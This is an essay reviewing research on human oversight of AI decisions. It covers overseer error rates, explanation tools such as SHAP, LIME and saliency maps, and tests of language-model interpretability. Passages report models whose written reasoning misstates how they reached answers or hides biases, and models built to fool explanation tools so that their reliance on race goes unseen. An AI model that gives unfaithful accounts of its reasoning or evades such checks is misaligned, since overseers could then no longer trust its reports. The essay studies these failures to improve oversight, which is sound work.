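It also changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. Oversight then helps if pH times the harm from an uncorrected error exceeds (1 − p)F times the harm from a spoiled output. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out that when pharmacies use software to recognise pills, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a missed error can put the wrong drug in the bottle. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the overseer in the third row of the table becomes useful, preventing 800 units of harm and causing 90.

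At that ratio, however, even the random overseer comes out ahead, by 200 to 180, and so would someone who overrode everything. Neither has noticed anything about any particular output. They have only replaced more serious mistakes with less serious ones, which the provider could also do by making the system more cautious. In recruitment, the ratio also depends on whose losses are counted. An employer with 19 other good candidates loses little by rejecting a twentieth, but that candidate may lose a job.

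Knowledge of the model helps an overseer catch errors only if it increases their sensitivity, so that H rises relative to F. An explanation that only makes the recruiter more suspicious raises both H and F, and one that only reassures them lowers both. Anything else that helps the recruiter tell good verdicts from bad ones would work just as well as such knowledge.

The calculation assumes that someone can say which outputs are wrong, but what counts as unfair is partly a matter of choice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider treats a low selection rate for a minority group as a sign of unfairness. If ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which counts as a warning under the provider's standard. But the difference is one person. It is also unclear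 whether that standard binds the employer's overseer, and a complete account of how the model works would not settle this.

An employer could measure H and F by slipping known errors into a recruiter's workload. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such tests with checklists, which are much cheaper. An auditor can tick "the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI" for a recruiter whose H is zero. But a proper test requires expertise in experiments with people, and its result may not hold in another workplace or after the system is updated.

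### Monitoring a system that does the job better

The classic argument that overseers must be able to follow a system predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to monitor them. Designers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer decides faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the operator has no good basis for that judgement either. Bainbridge calls monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

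Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if other methods would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point where the disagreement begins. The recruiter with a language model has this problem, unlike the loan officer with a three-term formula. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because they can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is out of control. Language models do badly by this standard because the reasons they give for a wrong verdict are as fluent as those for a right one.

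The signal detection condition shows how hard oversight is when the system is more accurate than its overseers. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a hospital system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who get 80% right, and asks how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the diagnosis is a yes or a no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, and they override it whenever they disagree, then H is 80% and F is 20%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, which is what the doctors would achieve without the system. The doctors can improve on the system's accuracy only if they save their overrides for the kinds of case in which they are more reliable than it is. To do that, they need to know how reliable they and the system are in each kind of case, which is different from knowing how the system works.

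Bainbridge's argument has less force when employers buy a ranking tool because it is cheap and fast, as many do, whether or not it judges applicants better than a recruiter does. The recruiter could assess the applicant ranked 143rd by reading the CV, but does not have time to read all 200. More time, or a good way of choosing which CVs to read, would help this recruiter more than seeing the model's internals.

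Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the broader demand that an overseer should generally understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how these interact and how the system responds to change. One of their reasons is that a second reviewer can make up for the first one's carelessness, but not for a lack of understanding that both share. If nobody in the office knows that the tool misreads translated CVs, a third recruiter will probably not notice the errors either. This is a good argument for knowing how the tool fails, but a weaker one for knowing its design, because a table of error rates would fill the same gap. Manheim and Homewood themselves describe detecting failures as the fundamental requirement, which understanding helps to meet. They also argue that live oversight is not meaningful when language models change the code of complex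 software, because even the software's own developers often cannot foresee the effects. They add that tests or formal guarantees can still cover such changes.

### Who takes the blame

Some critics worry less about the errors that an uninformed overseer misses than about who is blamed for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. The term compares the operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

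Elish's main historical case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Later inquiries also found that the control room was badly designed and that managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

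The operators needed to know the state of the plant that morning, and a water gauge would have helped them more than a better theory of reactors. The case therefore supports the demand for epistemic access without showing that this access must include the inner workings of the automation. It bears more directly on responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A recruiter who cannot tell good verdicts from bad ones lacks epistemic access, so it would be unfair to blame them for approving a bad one, although their signature makes them easy to blame.

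A related idea is that a system's behaviour must be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this test to an Indian ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national identity system, and concludes that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when the shop denied someone food. The test requires someone to understand the system, but that person could be an engineer at the provider rather than the shopkeeper, if the engineer also has the power to change the system and has to answer for it.

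Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the overseeing. When people cannot, Green argues, the policies fail, and they also make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it.

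Green's argument exposes a limit of the signal detection condition, which compares a system with an overseer to the same system without one. Under that comparison, an overseer who changes nothing appears harmless. But suppose caseworkers deciding alone are right 92% of the time, and a public agency would replace them with a system that is right 90% of the time only if a person signed off on each decision. If that person changes nothing, the promise of oversight has allowed accuracy to fall from 92% to 90%.

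Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. Green proposes this instead of a better-informed overseer. The proposal allows for an overseer who knows nothing about the model's internals, if the agency can show that they catch errors. It is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people can oversee a system because they have received an explanation.

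### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against using opaque models where the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation produced by a separate method cannot be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right about the model in 90% of cases, the overseer cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong.

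Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, such as age or number of previous convictions, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product with a secret formula, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules about age, sex and criminal history predicted new arrests about as well. Readable rules also let a person find mistakes in the data, as the loan officer did with the missed payment that was the bank's error.

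This argument is strong for scoring systems, and employers could make more use of it than they might think. If the job requires a forklift licence and two years' experience, a short checklist may do most of what the language model does. But people use language models because CVs are free text, and no simple list of rules reads free text nearly as well. A hybrid might use the model to extract facts, which a recruiter can check against the CV, and then score them with a readable formula. Some opacity would remain in how the model chooses what to extract.

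Rudin's proposal gives the overseer the reasons for the model's output but no evidence that those reasons are good. The same is true of the lending formula fitted to borrowers from good years.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

People who argue that an overseer need not understand the system usually cite examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium for mood disorders for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when causal knowledge is incomplete, verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it does so. Plausible theories have often misled doctors until careful trials corrected the errors.

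Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that it is unclear what people mean by an interpretable algorithm, and that they usually want one for some further purpose, such as justifying belief in the output or detecting discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), describe what could justify belief in an opaque system's results, including validation tests, robustness checks, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add an important qualification to the reliability view, that having good reason to trust a result does not by itself give a doctor sufficient reason to act on it.

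*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s that is evidence against relying on test results alone. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using the rule to decide whom to send home could have been deadly. A neural network had scored better on the test data, but it had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers decided against using it. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that the test should have measured what happens to people with asthma who receive ordinary care, but the researchers learned this by reading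 the rule.

The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. Lithium is the same substance every year, but the maker of a rented language model can change it overnight. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that people learn by experience when to trust a system, and that an update can make this experience misleading without their noticing. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, so the paper proposes requiring providers to disclose only changes above a certain threshold. Drug trials also record how patients fare with and without the drug, but employers seldom find out how rejected applicants would have performed. A claim that a ranking tool is 90% accurate therefore usually means that it agrees with recruiters 90% of the time.

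Information about a system's reliability must also be fairly detailed to help an overseer. A recruiter who knows only that 90% of a tool's verdicts are right has no reason to override one rather than another, and does best to override none. That level of accuracy may justify using the tool, but it leaves the recruiter with nothing to do.

The result is different for the ranking tool described earlier, which agreed with experienced recruiters on 920 of 1,000 applications but on only 66 of the 100 with translated CVs. Suppose the recruiters are correct, and the overseer rereads only the translated CVs and judges 90% of them correctly. The overseer then corrects about 31 errors and reverses about 7 correct verdicts, raising the number of correct verdicts from 920 to about 944. H is only 38%, but F is below 1%, which easily meets the condition. The overseer achieves this without knowing why the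 model handles translated CVs badly, though the other 46 errors, scattered among the other 900 applications, remain uncorrected.

Overseers also don't all need to act at the same time or have the same knowledge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from monitoring a system's results over days or weeks, which developers might do to recalibrate or retrain it. Under this division of labour, someone at the provider investigates why translated CVs cause trouble, and the recruiter needs only the warning.

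*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that requiring overseers to understand an AI system holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. A recruiter who rejects an applicant without AI cannot report what happened in their own brain, and the reasons they give may be invented. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they chose it.

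This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the reasons people give are always their real ones, but it does not show that people and models should be treated the same way. A prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants to one employer, while a flawed model may reject the same person at a hundred employers. People also have much more experience of how other people go wrong than of how language models do. If the reasons people give are so unreliable, there is also reason to doubt the overseer's account of why they approved a verdict.

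### Checking the answer instead of the model

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation can help a person make better decisions than the person or the AI would alone, but only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For example, anyone can trace a line drawn through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, without knowing how the computer found the route. A list of the features that most influenced a prediction usually doesn't let a person check the prediction, even if the list accurately reflects how the system made it.

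This is probably the best answer to Bainbridge. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and for those a person can oversee a system that far outperforms them. It also shows why a true explanation can be useless. The recruiter may learn that frequent job changes lowered the applicant's rank and still not know whether the rank is right.

The decisions that worry lawmakers most are often hard to check. Nobody can look up whether an applicant will do well in a job or a borrower will repay. A recruiter can check the facts cited for a verdict, but checking the verdict itself more or less means making the decision again. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work. When checking takes as much work as the original task, an employer must either pay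 for that work or leave the decisions unchecked.

### What the rejected applicant wants to know

An overseer can verify that an output is correct without discovering that the system produced it for a bad reason. Suppose the applicant ranked 143rd really is less qualified than the others, but the model placed them there because of a foreign-sounding surname. A recruiter who rereads the CV will agree with the rank and find no error, even though the applicant has a serious complaint.

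Whether an overseer must understand the system depends on what the oversight is for. In the Dagstuhl seminar's report, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists several objectives besides reducing risk, including human autonomy and accountability. In-Mind's essay distinguishes detecting errors from making decisions transparent and open to challenge. It also warns that people may trust a system more because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that the human overseeing it can explain it.

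Understanding how a model works is one of several ways an overseer can catch errors. It is useful when it reveals mistakes that other methods miss, as with the pneumonia rule. An overseer does not need it when measuring error rates or checking the answer directly would catch the errors just as well.

Justifying the use of a system is different from giving reasons to the person it affects. Being right nine times out of ten may be an excellent reason for an employer to use a system, but it doesn't explain the decision in a particular applicant's case. London's medical examples are also less helpful here. A patient and a doctor both want the treatment that works, and the patient may not care why it does, whereas a rejected applicant and an employer have opposed interests. The applicant wants to know what counted against them so they can correct it, improve on it or contest it.

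Krishnan would ask what the applicant needs the reasons for and then look for another way to meet that need. This works to some extent, since a provider can test for discrimination by changing the surnames on CVs, and an employer can publish its criteria. But a test on a thousand CVs shows how the system treats people in general, and it may have treated this applicant differently.

The reasons do not have to explain the mechanism fully, however. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that a user can "say why" a system's output has changed after an update if they understand enough to identify the main basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it. By the same standard, an applicant could be satisfied to learn that the missing licence decided the matter, provided that this is true. Meeting this standard is much easier than following billions of multiplications, but it still requires a faithful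 explanation of this particular output, which neither average reliability nor a correct answer provides.

An employer can avoid the problem by giving the recruiter's own reasons, if the recruiter really reconsidered the case. But the recruiter has usually seen "not recommended" first. Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output can act as an anchor, drawing attention to the facts that agree with it, so the recruiter's reasons may partly restate the tool's recommendation. As a simple countermeasure, they mention showing overseers the output only after they have decided. This takes as long as deciding without the tool, so the employer doesn't save the time it had hoped to.

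## Tests of explanation tools for scoring and classification systems

An overseer who needs a faithful reason for one particular output usually has to get it from a tool. Researchers have tested such tools longest on conventional systems, which turn a loan file into a score or an X-ray into a list of findings. Suppose the bank replaces its three-term lending formula with a model that averages several hundred decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The loan officer cannot read that model, so the supplier adds explanations. The officer, or a radiologist with similar software, is likely to get one or more of these:

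| Tool | Question it answers | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each fact move this output away from the average? | Missed payments added 0.35 to the risk |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the image contributed most? | A coloured patch over the lower left lung |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would give a different result? | Six more months in the job |
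| Confidence score | How strongly does the model favour its answer? | Pneumonia, 70% |

### How a Shapley value divides the credit

The best-known form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and recently changed jobs. The predicted risk is 0.2 with neither fact known, 0.5 with only the missed payments known, 0.3 with only the job change known, and 0.7 with both known.

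A's contribution depends on the order in which the facts arrive. If A comes first, it raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.5. If it comes after B, it raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.7. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

A: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.35

B: ½ × (0.3 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.15

The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between 0.7 and the starting point of 0.2. With 20 facts there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so SHAP, the usual software for this, often uses a sample of them. LIME, the main alternative, generates many altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real applicant. It then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

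To calculate a score "with A alone", the tool still has to fill in B, because the model needs a value for every fact. It can draw B from all applicants, or only from those who share this applicant's A. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the two approaches agree only when the facts are independent of each other. Suppose a model uses postcode and ignores nationality, but the foreign nationals in the bank's records are exactly the applicants from one postcode. The model gives these people a risk of 0.7, compared with an average of 0.2. The first approach attributes the whole 0.5 difference to postcode. The second attributes 0.25 to each fact, because the postcode can be inferred from nationality alone. An officer looking for discrimination would want both results but will probably see only one, without being told which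 approach produced it.

### What the 0.35 leaves out

The credits of 0.35 and 0.15 would be the same whether 70% or 30% of such applicants default, because they are calculated from the model's outputs without checking whether borrowers defaulted. They therefore cannot show whether the prediction is right.

If SHAP attributes 0.35 of an applicant's risk score to missed payments, the score would not necessarily fall by 0.35 had the applicant missed none. Suppose a model uses only the number of credit cards and gives a risk of 0.5 for three cards, 0.3 for four and 0.2 on average. Someone with three cards gets an attribution of +0.3 for cards, yet a fourth card would lower their risk to 0.3. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can in the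 worst case do no better than guessing whether increasing an input increases the output. The attributions are reliable for a simple linear model, but the methods also gave wrong answers in tests on standard datasets. The paper recommends the simpler approach of changing the input and running the model again.

Even that shows only how the model would respond, not whether a fourth card would make the person more likely to repay. A model trained on past records has learned who defaulted, which may have little to do with why they defaulted. For the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, for example, a perfectly faithful attribution would have reported that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

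Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the bank used its original formula and refused loans above a risk of 30%. The applicant with three missed payments and two years in the job, whose risk was 35%, would fall below the limit after about six more months in the job. One fewer missed payment would also have brought the risk below the limit, so the software has to select which change to report. The EU Court of Justice suggested that information like this might satisfy an applicant, but the loan officer can't tell from it whether the refusal was a mistake.

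### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

Asking whether a coloured patch over the lung is in a sensible place, as a radiologist naturally would, is a poor test of an explanation tool. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network.

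Saliency maps did better at exposing a planted fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest, so that it learned to recognise the backgrounds. The maps highlighted the backgrounds. But the researchers knew what to look for, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that spotting a misleading cue is harder when nobody suspects it.

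Those results are older, and passing the randomisation tests shows only that a map depends on the model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether maps that pass can also reveal errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-randomisation test. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so the maps had many errors to reveal.

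The study scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If the maps were informative, correct flags should usually score higher than wrong ones. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct flag scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time for one network and 52% for the other, which is about chance. When flags were instead scored by the networks' confidence, measured as the distance from the threshold for flagging a finding, the correct flag scored higher about 65% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues give a convincing reason for the maps' poor result. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a real finding.

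For one network, the maps did carry some information in Hanoi, though less than confidence did:

| Rule for that network's 1,160 flags in Hanoi | Wrong flags removed, out of 656 | Correct flags removed, out of 504 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the less confident half | about 412 (63%) | about 168 (33%) |
| Discard the half with the worse maps | about 364 (55%) | about 216 (43%) |

The percentages correspond to H and F in the earlier calculation. Even the confidence rule would do more harm than good if missing a disease were more than about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the maps to a warning score tuned at the training hospital made the score worse in Hanoi. Better-looking maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

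The study reduced each map to one number and did not have radiologists read the maps, so an expert might learn more from them. It is still strong evidence against treating a sensible-looking map as a sign that the finding is correct.

### Explanations that hide what a model uses

An overseer may want an explanation mainly to see whether a model relies on race or sex. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based decisions about real people on race or sex alone, yet LIME and SHAP usually produced innocent-looking explanations for them. Both tools test a model on invented people, whose combinations of facts often look unlike real records, so a dishonest supplier can build a model that behaves differently on them. Researchers have since worked on defences, such as the one *SHLIME* (2025) proposes.

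Honest suppliers can produce misleading explanations too. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine choices, such as whether to group ages into bands or how to encode race, can change how important a fact appears.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this effect on a model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether someone earns over $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed but rounded each person's age into 3, 5 or 10 bands before the model received it. For 45% to 94% of the 120 people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by more than it normally would between runs. Part of this change is legitimate, because rounding alters the model's input. The order of the facts also barely changed, so an officer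 who reads only the top three would have noticed nothing.

LIME had a different weakness, which is that its results can vary between runs. In four of the six conditions, rounding changed its figure for age no more than rerunning LIME did. A supplier can make the reruns match by fixing the random numbers that LIME uses, but this doesn't make the figure more accurate.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

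The loan officer could try to guard against such problems by using two explanation tools, but the tools may disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. The team then compared six methods. On a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP, however, agreed closely on images when both worked with the same large patches.

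More recent work on credit data finds the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP's and LIME's lists of the ten most important features in a credit-risk model had eight in common, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Even when methods agree, they may not be correct. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a feature in a German credit dataset on which three attribution methods agreed but a rule-based explanation indicated the opposite.

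Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities, as the two approaches did in the postcode example. They advise checking that two methods share the same settings before reading anything into a conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to facts that interact or depend on each other, and divides the cases into groups within which the methods agree better. That should make explanations more consistent, but it cannot establish which of them was right. Outside artificial tests such as the pasted birds, nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that the substitute measures of quality conflict as well. Users therefore receive explanations "of unknown and varying correctness", as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does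 Explanation Correctness Matter?*

Changing the model can change the explanation even when the explanation method and the decision stay the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets. In about 35% of the comparisons, SHAP ranked the facts very differently for the two models (a rank correlation below 0.5). Models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas, disagreed most. SHAP may not be at fault, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But the reasons a bank gives a refused applicant, and the advice in a counterfactual explanation, may depend on which of two equally accurate models the bank bought.

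### Warnings about unusual cases

An overseer who cannot recheck every case most needs to know which ones the model is likely to get wrong, and even an entirely faithful explanation may not identify them. Suppose the bank fitted its original formula only to borrowers with up to ten years in their jobs, and someone applies after thirty years with no missed payments. The log-odds are −2 − 0.5 × 30 = −17, a default risk of about one in 24 million. The score implies near certainty, but no bank has evidence for a risk that low. An attribution would still correctly report that the years in the job lowered the risk, and a counterfactual would correctly report what would change the decision.

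Saliency maps can look normal even when a network is given images unlike those it was trained on. When Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on quite different images, some of its maps resembled those of a network trained on clothing. A numerical comparison showed that the two networks ranked the pixels in almost unrelated ways, but an overseer sees only the maps and not this comparison.

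Recent theory suggests that rare cases are also where explanations are most likely to fail. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that an explanation can closely match a model on the usual mix of cases yet contain an error that becomes apparent after a modest shift towards rare ones. For example, an explanation that is wrong only about self-employed applicants will look excellent in tests if they are 1% of the total, but it will be wrong for one applicant in five if a factory closes and their share rises to 20%.

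Confidence scores are more useful, but they need checking against outcomes. A score of 70% is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 cases with that score turn out as predicted, and a system can lose this calibration when it is used at a new site. One of the networks in the X-ray study detected under 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42% at the hospital where it was trained. A radiologist who looked only at the maps for flagged findings would not have seen the missed cases. The network still ranked the patients fairly well, so Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on local cases before using such a system.

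A dedicated detector for unusual inputs is a more direct solution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a handwritten 5 that a model misread as a 0. The detector flagged the image because it was unlike most of the training examples. The software then displayed the most similar examples from the predicted class and from other classes. The closest were 5s, and the examples helped a person work out the right answer.

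The system also has to act on such a warning. The EDPS cautions that even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on, instead of handing the unusual case to a person, unless its designers have built in a way to stop. It suggests that a system for assessing benefit claims should alert a person when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. The bank could start by sending the officer every applicant with a value outside the range in the training data. This would catch the applicant with thirty years in one job, but not one with an unusual combination of ordinary values.

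## Tests of the tools for interpreting large language models

In 2023 the computer scientist Samuel Bowman wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that no technique could satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. That remains roughly true of complete explanations, but researchers have since built tools that give partial ones, and have tested several of these tools on cases where they knew the right answer in advance.

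### Changing the prompt

The recruiter can test whether the job changes counted against the applicant ranked 143rd by running the model many times with and without them. If the model writes "not recommended" in 60% of runs with the job changes and 40% without them, the recruiter would need nearly 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can do this easily for one applicant, though perhaps not for every sentence in 200 CVs.

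Access to the model's probabilities makes the job much quicker. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues published in 2024, deletes random sets of sentences from the text a model was given and records how probable the original answer remains each time. It then fits a formula with one weight per sentence:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁ × (1 if sentence 1 is kept) + w₂ × (1 if sentence 2 is kept) + …

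This method works much like LIME, applied to sentences. A few dozen altered versions of the prompt are usually enough. The researchers checked the weights given to sentences by deleting the top-ranked ones and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. The method needs the probability of one fixed answer under many different prompts, which suppliers of closed models seldom provide.

Deletion tests have two limits that more runs cannot remove. If both the employment dates and the cover letter reveal the job changes, deleting only one may leave the verdict unchanged, even though together they decided it. Deletion can also introduce a new feature. Removing the three short jobs from the CV leaves a three-year gap, which the model may react to.

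Swapping one name for another avoids most of this, and has produced probably the most relevant result for recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models CVs that differed only in their signals of race and gender. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this, so a person reading it would have missed the influence of race and gender.

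The approach also works on tools that don't produce written reasons. Punzi and colleagues explain that many recruitment systems turn the CV and the job description into lists of numbers and score how similar the lists are. An employer can still test such a system by submitting the same CV under another name.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest tool to use is the model's own written explanation of its output, but there is direct evidence that such explanations can be wrong about how the model works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, an explanation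 it presumably learned from textbooks in its training data.

Models will also justify decisions they never made. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) wrote 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion, or a combination of these. Veldanda told five models the decision and asked them to explain it, which produced 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda also asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenarios.

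The study's main finding is that the explanations differed between groups on all eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons. This is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it seems, because the main analysis uses the size of each difference and ignores its direction. Any two texts differ a little in length, so the average would be above zero even if the models treated the groups identically. The study describes no comparison between two names from the same group to measure this baseline.

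Fewer differences ran in a consistent direction, and they were smaller. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more reasons. People presented as Muslim received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than people presented as Christian, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the differences by race was statistically significant. Of the 25 comparisons of this kind, four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. Gender and religion may well have a real effect, but this needs a larger test.

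Veldanda measured style and did not check whether the reasons were true. A recruiter might still reasonably take a longer list of reasons as a sign of a stronger case against an applicant, even though the decision here was the same in both versions. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

### The hint test for written reasoning

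Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is more reason to trust this than an explanation written afterwards, because it can affect the answer. The standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful is to introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model still answers B, the researcher discards the case. If it now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch, and someone, or more often now another model, checks whether the chain of thought mentions relying on the hint. The score is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions this.

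Some switches would have happened without the hint, and researchers can correct for them. Suppose a question has four options and, after a hint suggests C, 30% of answers switch to C and another 6% switch to A or D. That averages 3% for each unsuggested option, so about 3 of the 30 percentage points for C are probably also due to chance. This leaves about 90% of the switches to C attributable to the hint, so researchers divide the score by 0.9.

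*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) reports an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The researchers added biases to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one condition, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

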